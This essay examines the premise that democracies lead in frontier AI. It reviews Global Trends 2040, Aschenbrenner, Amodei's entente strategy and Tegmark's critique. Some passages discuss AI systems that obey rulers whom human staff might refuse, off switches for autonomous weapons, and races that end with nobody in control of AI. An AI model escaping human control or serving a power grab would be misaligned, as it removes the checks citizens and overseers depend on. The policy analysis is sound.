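# The premise that a democratic coalition leads in frontier AI scenarios

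## The premise and the four claims it contains

Many published scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence share the premise that the United States and allied liberal democracies lead in developing frontier AI, and that their democratic political order is still intact at the end. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. One example is *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In the favourable one of its two futures, "the democracy-led international order is anchored through the transition to transformative AI".

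The premise contains four claims, though writers usually state it as one. Any one of the four could turn out false while the other three hold. The examples below are invented.

1. Developers in democracies hold the frontier. Suppose a laboratory in a Gulf monarchy, with cheap electricity and well-paid foreign engineers, trains the best model of 2029. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands still coordinate their AI policy and still change governments at elections. Their citizens still decide what their own, slightly weaker systems may do. Only the frontier has moved.
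2. Those democracies act as a coalition. An American company leads by a year, but Washington refuses to let allied governments use its model, and the allies retaliate by dropping their export controls on chipmaking machines. Every country involved remains a democracy with its voters in charge of AI at home. There is just no coalition.
3. They stay democracies through the transition. Here the American lead is secure and the alliance's treaties remain in force. A president who won a fair election replaces much of the civil service with AI systems that answer to the White House, sets them to auditing the other party's donors, and wins the next election against almost nobody. Claim 4 survives this example, because it concerns what democracies do with AI, and the country has stopped being one.
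4. Control by democracies brings democratic outcomes. An outcome is democratic if the people affected keep a real say over the use of AI and can reverse decisions. Imagine a coalition that leads, holds together and votes freely, and that also supplies the systems that assess taxes and guard the border in a small country unable to build its own. The people there never elected the ministers who set the rules, and they cannot switch the systems off.

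Combining the claims makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a chart of benchmark scores supports claim 1 but is not evidence about whether American courts will still work in 2030.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

A scenario is a worked-out story of a possible future. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited article by Börjeson and colleagues, notes that in futures studies the word can mean either a picture of a future state or an account of how things develop. The article sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how to reach a chosen target (normative). According to a teaching page from Aalto University, predictive scenarios often run forward from trends and past data, while explorative ones start from the present and follow several plausible paths. Normative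 scenarios work backwards from an end state that somebody wants.

AI scenarios divide along roughly the same lines, and writers often say which kind they have written. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast. It tells a dated story of the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings, and states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". *AI 2040*, a follow-up from the same group, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this as what should happen, adding only that it is plausible enough to aim for. A warning describes something that can happen and is chosen because it is bad. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI but was writing for himself, collected several warnings in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay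 on his blog, Windows on Theory.

These labels matter because an unexamined assumption does different damage in each kind of document.

Treating the four claims as one distorts the odds in a forecast. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, should give all four together about 41 percent (0.8⁴). Even at 90 percent each, the total is only about 66 percent. A forecaster who never separates the claims is likely to feel much surer than that. Readers also can't tell whether the forecasters considered and predicted a stable American democracy or just assumed it as background.

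A warning with the same flaw, one that takes stable democracy for granted, will lead readers to prepare for a foreign rival or a rogue AI and leave their own government unwatched. Barak acknowledges this assumption in his essay. He considers the fear that AI will split society into a rich few and a "permanent underclass", and replies that this is not tenable as long as Americans keep their democratic system, because fear or dislike of AI unites voters of both parties and a government facing widespread economic pain would have to respond. He then says that this argument assumes democracy survives, and that many people worry about that assumption. Had he left that out, a reader might have been reassured about inequality without noticing that the argument depends on democracy surviving.

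The damage is probably worst in a recommendation, since people may act on it. A plan that gives elected governments an overwhelming advantage in AI strengthens them against their own citizens as well as foreign rivals. That may be acceptable if claim 3 holds, but if it fails, the plan will have given that advantage to a government that ended elections. In a comment beneath the announcement of *AI 2040*, one admirer of the plan wrote that its political assumptions were the ones left implicit, and objected that it never addresses the possibility of the American government simply taking over the AI companies.

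A scenario can also be of more than one kind. Anthropic describes its two futures as hypothetical, which suggests exploration, but it then lists the policies that would bring about the better one, so I treat the scenario as a recommendation when judging the premise.

### Compute and the lead

Claim 1 is the easiest of the four to measure, and it depends mainly on two concepts. The first is compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Anthropic treats compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Models have grown more capable with more compute for over a decade. A company needs compute to train models, serve customers, and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

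Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily control. Engineers emigrate and ideas leak, but chips are physical goods that a state can count and refuse to export. Making the best chips takes companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so claim 1 depends on claim 2 in practice. If an American lead depends on export controls, it also depends on what the Dutch and Japanese governments allow their firms to sell.

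The other concept is the lead, the time a rival needs to match the current best systems. Some analysts express the gap in test scores instead. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and described it as near parity. That figure is hard to interpret because a rival might take three weeks to close such a gap, or a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, measured the delay and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap always between four and 14 months.

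Both descriptions can be accurate, but the one in months is more useful to scenario writers because it shows how long a government has before the other side can do the same thing. In Anthropic's favourable future, the American lead is 12 to 24 months, so Chinese laboratories get the abilities of a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies have that time to write the rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues also use months for companies, placing their fictional front-runner's rivals three to nine months behind it.

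Months and scores can be converted into each other, but only roughly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead equals about eight points. But Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by eight points and four months in early 2026. The mismatch probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps, one release at a time, which an average pace smooths out.

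The amount of progress made in a month can also change. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research and the frontier moves twice as fast, a seven-month lead would equal 16 points instead of eight. Two scenarios with the same lead in months can therefore describe very different balances of power.

### What counts as a democracy, and what AI could change

Claim 3 also needs a measure. The V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg provides the most detailed one, drawing on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts countries into four regime types taken from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018).

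| Regime type | Elections | Rights and limits on power |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free, fair and multiparty | All that an electoral democracy has, plus a legislature and courts that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law |
| Electoral democracy | Free, fair and multiparty | Sufficient suffrage, freedom of expression and freedom of association, but weaker limits on the executive |
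| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive exist | Too little freedom or fairness for voters to hold rulers to account |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive, or no real competition in them | Basic democratic freedoms absent |

Lührmann and colleagues use scores to separate democracies from autocracies. A democracy's elections must score above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 both for being multiparty in practice and for being free and fair. The country must also score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, which combines 41 indicators and runs from 0 to 1. A liberal democracy must meet further thresholds for access to justice, transparent law enforcement, and limits on its executive. Measurement error alone can misclassify a country, so V-Dem places doubtful cases in a grey zone. At the end of 2025, 21 countries were in the grey zone between democracy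 and autocracy.

V-Dem calls any movement away from democracy autocratization. Nord and colleagues call it backsliding when it begins in a democracy, and democratic breakdown when that backsliding ends in autocracy. A backsliding country may therefore still be a democracy, and may remain one. The institute records an episode only when small yearly drops on the Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1, to avoid mistaking noise for decline.

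These distinctions give claim 3 a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading requires only that the leading countries still hold free elections. The strong reading also requires that they keep the courts, legislatures and equal rights that limit an executive between elections. The premise as most scenario writers state it needs the strong reading, but a scenario that ends with Americans voting meets only the weak one. The difference already matters for the United States, which V-Dem rated an electoral democracy for 2025 after more than 50 years as a liberal one.

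AI could put either reading in doubt because the stability of democracies may depend on people being able to refuse their rulers. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and backsliding all the way to dictatorship is rare, as *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and all of them can refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours argues that anyone who needs a workforce that large must convince it that the work is at least acceptable. AI systems could do the work without anyone having to convince them. On Windows on Theory, Barak imagines a data centre full of AI tax agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government ordered them to go after its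 opponents. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would also lose a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive. Anthropic makes the point about human enforcers too, but only in discussing authoritarian regimes, although the same mechanism could operate in a democracy. The outcome is far from certain. 80,000 Hours allows that AI may prove less powerful than expected, and that voters, the press and most of today's powerful people would fight hard to keep their influence, provided they could tell what was going on.

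## Early versions in Global Trends 2040 and Situational Awareness

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published a version of the premise in 2021, before most of the current AI scenarios existed. Its report *Global Trends 2040*, released on 8 April 2021, was the seventh in a series that had appeared every four years since 1997, early in each presidential term, to help officials plan. It contains five "plausible scenarios" for the world in 2040. The council disclaimed any specific prediction, so the scenarios are explorative in the terms used above. The overall outlook is bleak, and World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* called the report "a harrowing read". The optimistic exception is "Renaissance of Democracies", in which the United States and its allies lead a worldwide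 democratic revival.

### How technology revives democracy in the 2021 scenario

The full scenario is in *Scenarios for 2040*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), to which the council belongs. It starts with the success of the COVID-19 vaccines, which draws the world's attention to research. Institutes, government agencies, charities and companies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, begin to share information and coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields. Ten years of this collaboration lead to a series of breakthroughs. Productivity and incomes rise, and the economy booms. Governments now have the means to deliver better services, and they crack down on corruption and become more transparent. Trust in institutions recovers as a result. Old social divisions start to heal, and people become harder to fool, partly because of education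 and partly because new tools quickly debunk false information. By the mid-2030s the United States and its European and Asian allies lead in AI, robotics and several other technologies, and they set the international standards. Brazil, Indonesia, India and Nigeria see that democracy copes better than the alternative and fully embrace it.

In Global Trends 2040, China and Russia decline. A complete crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 begins a decade of harsher repression in China, and leading scientists and entrepreneurs from both countries seek asylum in the West. China also has an ageing population, heavy debt and an inefficient state-directed economy, and by 2029 it is stuck in the middle-income trap, where growth stalls before a country becomes rich. Russia suffers from a stagnating workforce, dependence on energy exports and infighting after Putin. Both countries threaten their neighbours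 and invest in disinformation, but this doesn't reverse their decline.

The democracies start this chain fragmented and distrustful, and recover near the end because of their technological lead. Later scenario writers mostly assume that democracies are healthy and ask whether they can get or keep the lead.

The council's version can be checked against events, and two of its links look weak so far. The first is the step from growth to trust. American companies have stayed ahead in AI, but V-Dem moved the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, so the lead has not brought a political recovery. This evidence is early, since the council allowed more than a decade for the whole process. But growth alone probably isn't enough to restore trust, because a boom can enrich companies and the treasury while most households see little of it. The council simply assumes that incomes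 rise. The second weak link is the idea that repression ruins innovation. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were only seven months behind American ones on average, a smaller gap than one would expect if China's best scientists had fled, as they do in the scenario.

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists raised that second doubt within days of the report's release, in *A Resurgence of Democracy in 2040?* (Aftergood, 2021). He observed that the council had left some assumptions undefended and others unstated. It would be "highly convenient", he wrote, if freedom guaranteed technological superiority, and he cited a study that described plenty of inventive work on military robotics in Russia, which often suppresses dissent cruelly. He also noted that the scenario needs foreign scientists to settle in the West, while American immigration rules made it hard for AI specialists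 to stay after their studies or to change jobs. Aftergood, in effect reading an explorative scenario as a recommendation, thought such mismatches could make the report useful because they show what a government that wanted this future would have to change.

The council's other four scenarios each drop some part of the premise:

- In "A World Adrift", major powers ignore international rules, and the OECD countries suffer slow growth, deepening divisions and political paralysis. These are the ills that the boom cures in "Renaissance of Democracies".
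- In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade freely and both put economic growth first. They still compete over technology and over how to govern, and neither model has won.
- In "Separate Silos", the world has split into self-sufficient blocs. The United States and the European Union are the centres of different ones, so there is no democratic coalition.
- In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global food catastrophe leads the European Union and China to head a coalition for environmental and economic reform. Democracies and an autocracy work on the same side, and the United States does not lead.

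Democracies are weak, divided or no longer in the lead in these futures. But in the council's summaries of all five scenarios, no leading democracy turns into an autocracy.

### The end of the Global Trends series

The council's Strategic Futures Group produced the series. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group in August 2025. Her team had reviewed a draft of the next edition and, according to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, found that it broke professional standards to push a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". ABC17 News noted that the fact sheet gave no evidence for this. According to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, that some of the material, specifically on climate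 change, had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

The group was cut as part of a larger downsizing. ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and expected to have about 1,300 after the reorganisation, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). ODNI still publishes a yearly survey of threats, but its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the year ahead.

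Without the draft, outsiders cannot judge whether the analysts slanted their work. But the official complaint counts disagreement with the president's priorities as part of the offence. Forecasters who had to agree with those priorities could not warn a president that his policies were failing. In "Renaissance of Democracies", governments become more open as their technology improves, but the government with the strongest AI industry closed the office that had published such scenarios.

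### Aschenbrenner's argument that the free world must win

Leopold Aschenbrenner stated the premise much more forcefully in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time he posted the essay, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Writing in Lawfare, Kannegieter described AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level, and questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's view that it could arrive as soon as 2027. Aschenbrenner's political argument concerns the next stage, superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

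In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essay's chapters, Aschenbrenner begins with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological gap of 20 to 30 years. He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would open a gap as wide as the one in 1991. He thinks such a lead might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

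By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lead is worth only about six years of military progress, far less than the coalition had. Aschenbrenner answers that if AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from greatly superhuman ones. His case that a short lead can be decisive therefore depends on how fast this "intelligence explosion" happens.

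Aschenbrenner didn't assume that democracies would keep the lead. The National Intelligence Council had expected repression to hold China back, but he expected China to compete seriously once its leaders grasped what was at stake. He argued that China could already make good enough chips, though at higher cost, and that in the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the algorithms or the finished models. He treated Claim 1, that developers in democracies hold the frontier, as a goal that required tight security and more power stations.

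Situational Awareness argues that losing the AI race would be so bad because a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Earlier dictators could fall to coups or popular revolts. A dictator with superintelligence could have AI systems check every citizen for disloyalty, with near-perfect lie detection, and could replace soldiers and police with robots that obey one person. Nobody would be left to mutiny, and opponents could hardly organise unseen. The argument is convincing about revolts and coups, provided the machines obey. It is less complete about other ways dictatorships end. A stronger foreign power could still defeat the dictator, unless he also held the military lead, and it is unclear whom the robots would obey after he died.

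Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right. He puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". A permanent dictatorship would make one ruler's mistakes permanent. But this reasoning counts against any winner who used superintelligence to shut down rivals and critics, including an elected one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist, and says he hopes Americans can rely on the wisdom of the founders who wrote their constitution.

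In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to have a lead of about two years. With a lead of only two months, he argues, the United States would race on without pausing for safety, while a longer lead would let it spend about six months checking that its systems were under control. Once the democracies were clearly going to win, they would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI. Dario Amodei later proposed an entente strategy with a similar order of events.

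That deal is motivated by the fear that AI can make a dictatorship permanent. Yet if it can, a promise of non-interference could leave the people of China under one for good. Aschenbrenner would require the other side to give up its own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dual-use applications. Those terms might keep it from getting the worst tools of control, but surveillance may not require superintelligence.

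### The government project and the people who check it

In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He allows for outright nationalisation but thinks a joint venture is more likely, in which the laboratories and cloud companies merge their efforts and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. In his scenario, Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries join. He models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without each other's consent.

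Aschenbrenner's case is partly practical, since he doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese spies or that competing startups would slow down together at a dangerous moment. His argument about who should command superintelligence bears on the premise. A chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the government, and he would rather trust the institutions that have limited American power for centuries, including the constitution, the courts, checks and balances, and a common dedication to liberal democracy. He adds that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and gives generals who refuse illegal orders as an example of these limits. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who defended long-tested institutions against untried designs. By contrast, he writes that the special governance structures of AI companies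 "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.

These reasons depend heavily on people. The military has more than a million members, and many of them would have to go along with a coup. Aschenbrenner recognizes in two other passages that machines can remove the need for human cooperation. Robot soldiers protect his imagined dictator from coups, and he explains in a footnote to the chapter on the project that a chief executive plotting a coup wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. He doesn't apply the point to the government project, although he expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete and force its replacement. If the new forces are machines that also take orders from someone else, a general's refusal to go along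 matters much less.

*Liberty by Design*, a work on governing an automated society, calls such human refusals "implicit guardrails", which full automation would remove. Some checks would last longer than others. Judges and members of Congress could remain human, but a ruling takes effect only when officials carry it out. If those officials are AI systems that answer to the White House, whether they carry it out depends on how someone configured them. Congress has leverage while the project needs trillions of dollars, but less once the data centres are running. Aschenbrenner also expects the allies to provide "helpful checks and balances". This is the only check that doesn't depend on American staff, since Japan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain. It would also weaken, because he wants the big computing clusters in the United States.

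Aschenbrenner's defenders could answer that he is comparing a president with a chief executive. A company has no courts or elections of its own, so a president starts out under more constraints, even if automation weakens the constraints on both. That is a reasonable argument about who should be in command, but it doesn't establish claim 3, that the leading country remains a democracy. Aschenbrenner himself asks how the checks and balances would work and says hardly anyone has tried to find out. His one concrete suggestion is that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

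Later writers on a national AI project have been less willing to rely on traditional checks and balances, and treat the checks as something people still have to design. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), like *Situational Awareness*, describes a race with China, but its discussion of oversight starts from the view that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project under direct government control. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, so that they can defend their share of power when their labour no longer gives them any.

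The project had not started by July 2025, when *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* described AI development as mainly private and subject to minimal oversight. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so the forecast could still come true, and if it does, his essay may have helped bring it about. He insists that his main claim is descriptive, but Gideon Futerman disputes this in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), arguing that talk of a national security race makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If Futerman is right, the essay can't be judged only as a forecast.

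The institutions behind these checks, which Aschenbrenner said had "withstood the test of hundreds of years", have since come under strain, even though no machine has replaced their staff. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reported critics' view that the president was dismantling much of what the intelligence agencies had built since the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), firings and withdrawn security clearances were teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) found that the flow of intelligence to Congress, which Aschenbrenner wanted involved, and across the federal government had slowed during Trump's second term and had sometimes stopped temporarily. Some staff were still willing to talk, since the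 article drew on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter.

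## Dario Amodei's entente of democracies

In October 2024, four months after *Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar plan in a much more optimistic essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could go right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

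He expects such systems to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by their nature, but he does not expect them to advance democracy in the same way. He argues that AI can help either side of a human conflict and will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. In the National Intelligence Council's optimistic scenario, prosperity revives democracy. Amodei calls the link between the two "a very loose trend" and recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" and that people who want it will have to fight for it.

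His plan for that fight is the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, then uses it to contain autocracies and win other countries over. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. The strategy has six steps:

1. The coalition secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, which in practice means building bigger data centres and training stronger models as fast as it can.
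3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses AI to gain "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower-era programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.
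6. The remaining adversaries, now isolated, find that they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", meaning the end of the Cold War, when Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy had won for good looked most convincing. (Aschenbrenner's 1991 refers to the Gulf War.) Democracies would be too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage, and might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Amodei says this would be very difficult and would need close cooperation between AI companies and governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure.

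The entente strategy is a recommendation, and its first three steps are meant to make claims 1 and 2 true. Claim 4, that control by democracies brings democratic outcomes, gets less attention. A country that joins at step 5 receives medicines and growth in return for supporting a strategy that other governments wrote, but the bargain doesn't give it a vote.

### What the strategy offers autocrats

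Amodei thinks that if democracies control the best AI, it may come to give democracy an advantage over autocracy inside every country. Democratic governments could use it to counter foreign propaganda and open channels of information that autocracies lack the skill to block. Repressive governments survive partly because people who dislike them don't know how many others feel the same. Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to change that, and Amodei imagines a superhumanly good AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket", which no dictator could censor.

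This makes step 6 harder to believe. The coalition would be asking China's leaders to stop competing while giving their citizens a tool for overthrowing them. Aschenbrenner's version of the deal at least included a promise not to interfere. Rulers who expect to lose power either way have little reason to accept, and might prefer to keep racing or to start a war while they still can. Amodei could reply that the change he describes is gradual, and that some rulers would prefer a comfortable decline to certain defeat. He may be right, but the strategy depends on the rulers of the most powerful autocracy thinking that way.

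The essay's discussion of democracies themselves is about how AI could improve them. Courts could use AI to reach more impartial decisions, monitors could catch violations of basic rights, and a patient AI adviser could help people claim every benefit the law entitles them to. Amodei mentions recent democratic backsliding in passing but doesn't consider what happens if a member of the coalition backslides while holding the military superiority of step 4.

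### Democracies on the list of dangers

Amodei did consider it fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. One of his five answers is that somebody might use it to seize power. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects AI to free autocrats from relying on people who might refuse their orders. He worries about four tools in particular, and sets a different limit on how democracies may use each.

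| Tool | What it could do for an autocrat | Limit for democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen | Legitimate for defence, but only with great caution and safeguards against control by a handful of people |
| AI surveillance | AI could break into computer systems, read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government | No domestic mass surveillance |
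| AI propaganda | A personal AI agent could get to know someone over years and shape all of that person's opinions | No domestic mass propaganda |
| Strategic decision-making | A "virtual Bismarck" could plan diplomacy, wars and the seizure of power itself | Legitimate for defence, but with scrutiny and guardrails |

He then ranks the actors he fears, judging them by their access to AI, the political power they already have, and their record of repression:

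1. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that the people most likely to suffer are the Chinese themselves.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. They can't advance the frontier, but a government could seize the data centres on its territory and use the AI running there.
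4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but not the legitimacy or infrastructure of a state. Amodei admits that this is awkward for him to say.

The second entry treats claim 3, that the leading democracies stay democracies, as something that could fail. Democracies have laws to stop their armies and spies from turning on the population. Amodei cites two from the United States, the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts domestic use of the military. He fears that AI could get around such laws because it takes so few people to operate, and he notes that some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode. He calls democracies armed with AI "the immune system we need to fight autocracies", but they could also turn on their own people.

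Even so, Amodei still wants to deny China chips, to supply AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies, and to see a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, because he sees no other way to stop them. He rejects a balance of power between several AI-armed states because each could still crush its own population, as the rival empires do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He adds a rule that the coalition's members should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

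The rule works best for surveillance and propaganda, where the forbidden act is fairly easy to recognise. Even there, existing law isn't enough. Amodei points out that the American government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution. It had little reason to when nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He therefore supports new legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits of this kind in 2026.

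The rule is much weaker for weapons. A drone army built to defend Taiwan wouldn't make the United States resemble China until a president sent it against American protesters, and by then a rule about proper use would help only if somebody had the power to stop the drones. Amodei sees this problem. His main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive, but in January he didn't say how a court or a committee of Congress would halt a drone.

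Amodei's ranking also has a problem that he doesn't discuss, which is that it describes the world before his strategy has worked. If the coalition denies China chips and pulls years ahead, the CCP loses much of its access to frontier AI, and the democracies come first by two of his three criteria, access to AI and political power. Only their better record of restraint would keep them off the top of the list. Amodei also warns of a runaway advantage, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and nobody can catch the leader. He concludes that autocracies must not get there first. But if a democracy gets there first and then stops being a democracy, the same advantage means no foreign power can restrain it.

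### The conditions added in June 2026

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), went a good deal further on limits at home. The essay appeared in June, a month after Anthropic's own paper on competition with China, and it contains four proposals for restraining democratic governments:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior human officers. A legal review panel or a court might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate oversight, or both.
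- The law should ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police.
- Congress should close the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing adverse action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

The off switch is the most important of these for claim 3, because it could provide the check that soldiers might have provided by refusing an illegal order. It works only if the executive hasn't secretly disabled it, and checking that is a job for engineers and inspectors as much as for judges.

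Amodei has also changed the condition for joining the coalition, from supporting the promotion of democracy in 2024 to accepting limits on what members do with AI in 2026. He now wants members to reject AI-powered repression and to adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He says it is more important than ever that the most powerful nations be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression", a fallback he did not include in 2024.

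This improves on the premise as most writers state it, since it makes part of claim 3 a condition of membership rather than an assumption. But Amodei names no body that would judge whether members still meet the condition, and no way to suspend one that doesn't. By his own account, the United States wouldn't fully qualify, because the loophole for purchased data is still open. The other members could hardly expel the country with the best models and most of the leading companies. They might have some influence through the parts of the chip supply chain they control, but he wants members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another.

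Under the rest of the strategy, members would still deny chips to adversaries, produce drones and cyberdefences together, and make life outside the coalition steadily less attractive. Amodei thinks a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He offers no calculation for this, and Aschenbrenner estimated that a similar lead would create a gap of decades rather than centuries.

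### A race that nobody may be able to win

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked the strategy within weeks of its first appearance. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that the entente would start a "suicide race", in which the first side to finish ruins both instead of getting ahead of its rival as it would in an ordinary arms race. His reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a nonhuman Big Brother, rather than the eternal 1991 Amodei hopes for. If he is right, it makes no difference whether a democracy or an autocracy builds AGI first, because neither will control it, and claims 2, 3 and 4 are moot.

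Tegmark argued that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and each side will cut corners on safety to beat the other. He also argued that safety research was far behind. Most work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, had trained models not to say bad things, he said, rather than not to want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He added that the first AGI would probably combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and that research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. Any company that claimed to have a secret plan would be lying, he argued, because if it lost the race, it would much rather its competitors knew how to control their AI.

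Tegmark says that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differ from him only in expecting humans to keep control of it. This is roughly true of Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that misalignment is a real risk but is neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles". He also wrote that the odds of overcoming AI's dangers are good if people act carefully.

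An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that without a race, a democracy and an autocracy are equally likely to build powerful AI first, and whichever builds it first has a 60 percent chance of keeping control of it. Racing raises the democracy's chance of being first to 90 percent, but the haste lowers the chance of keeping control to one in three.

| | Democracy in control | Autocracy in control | Nobody in control |
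|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Race | 30% | 3% | 67% |

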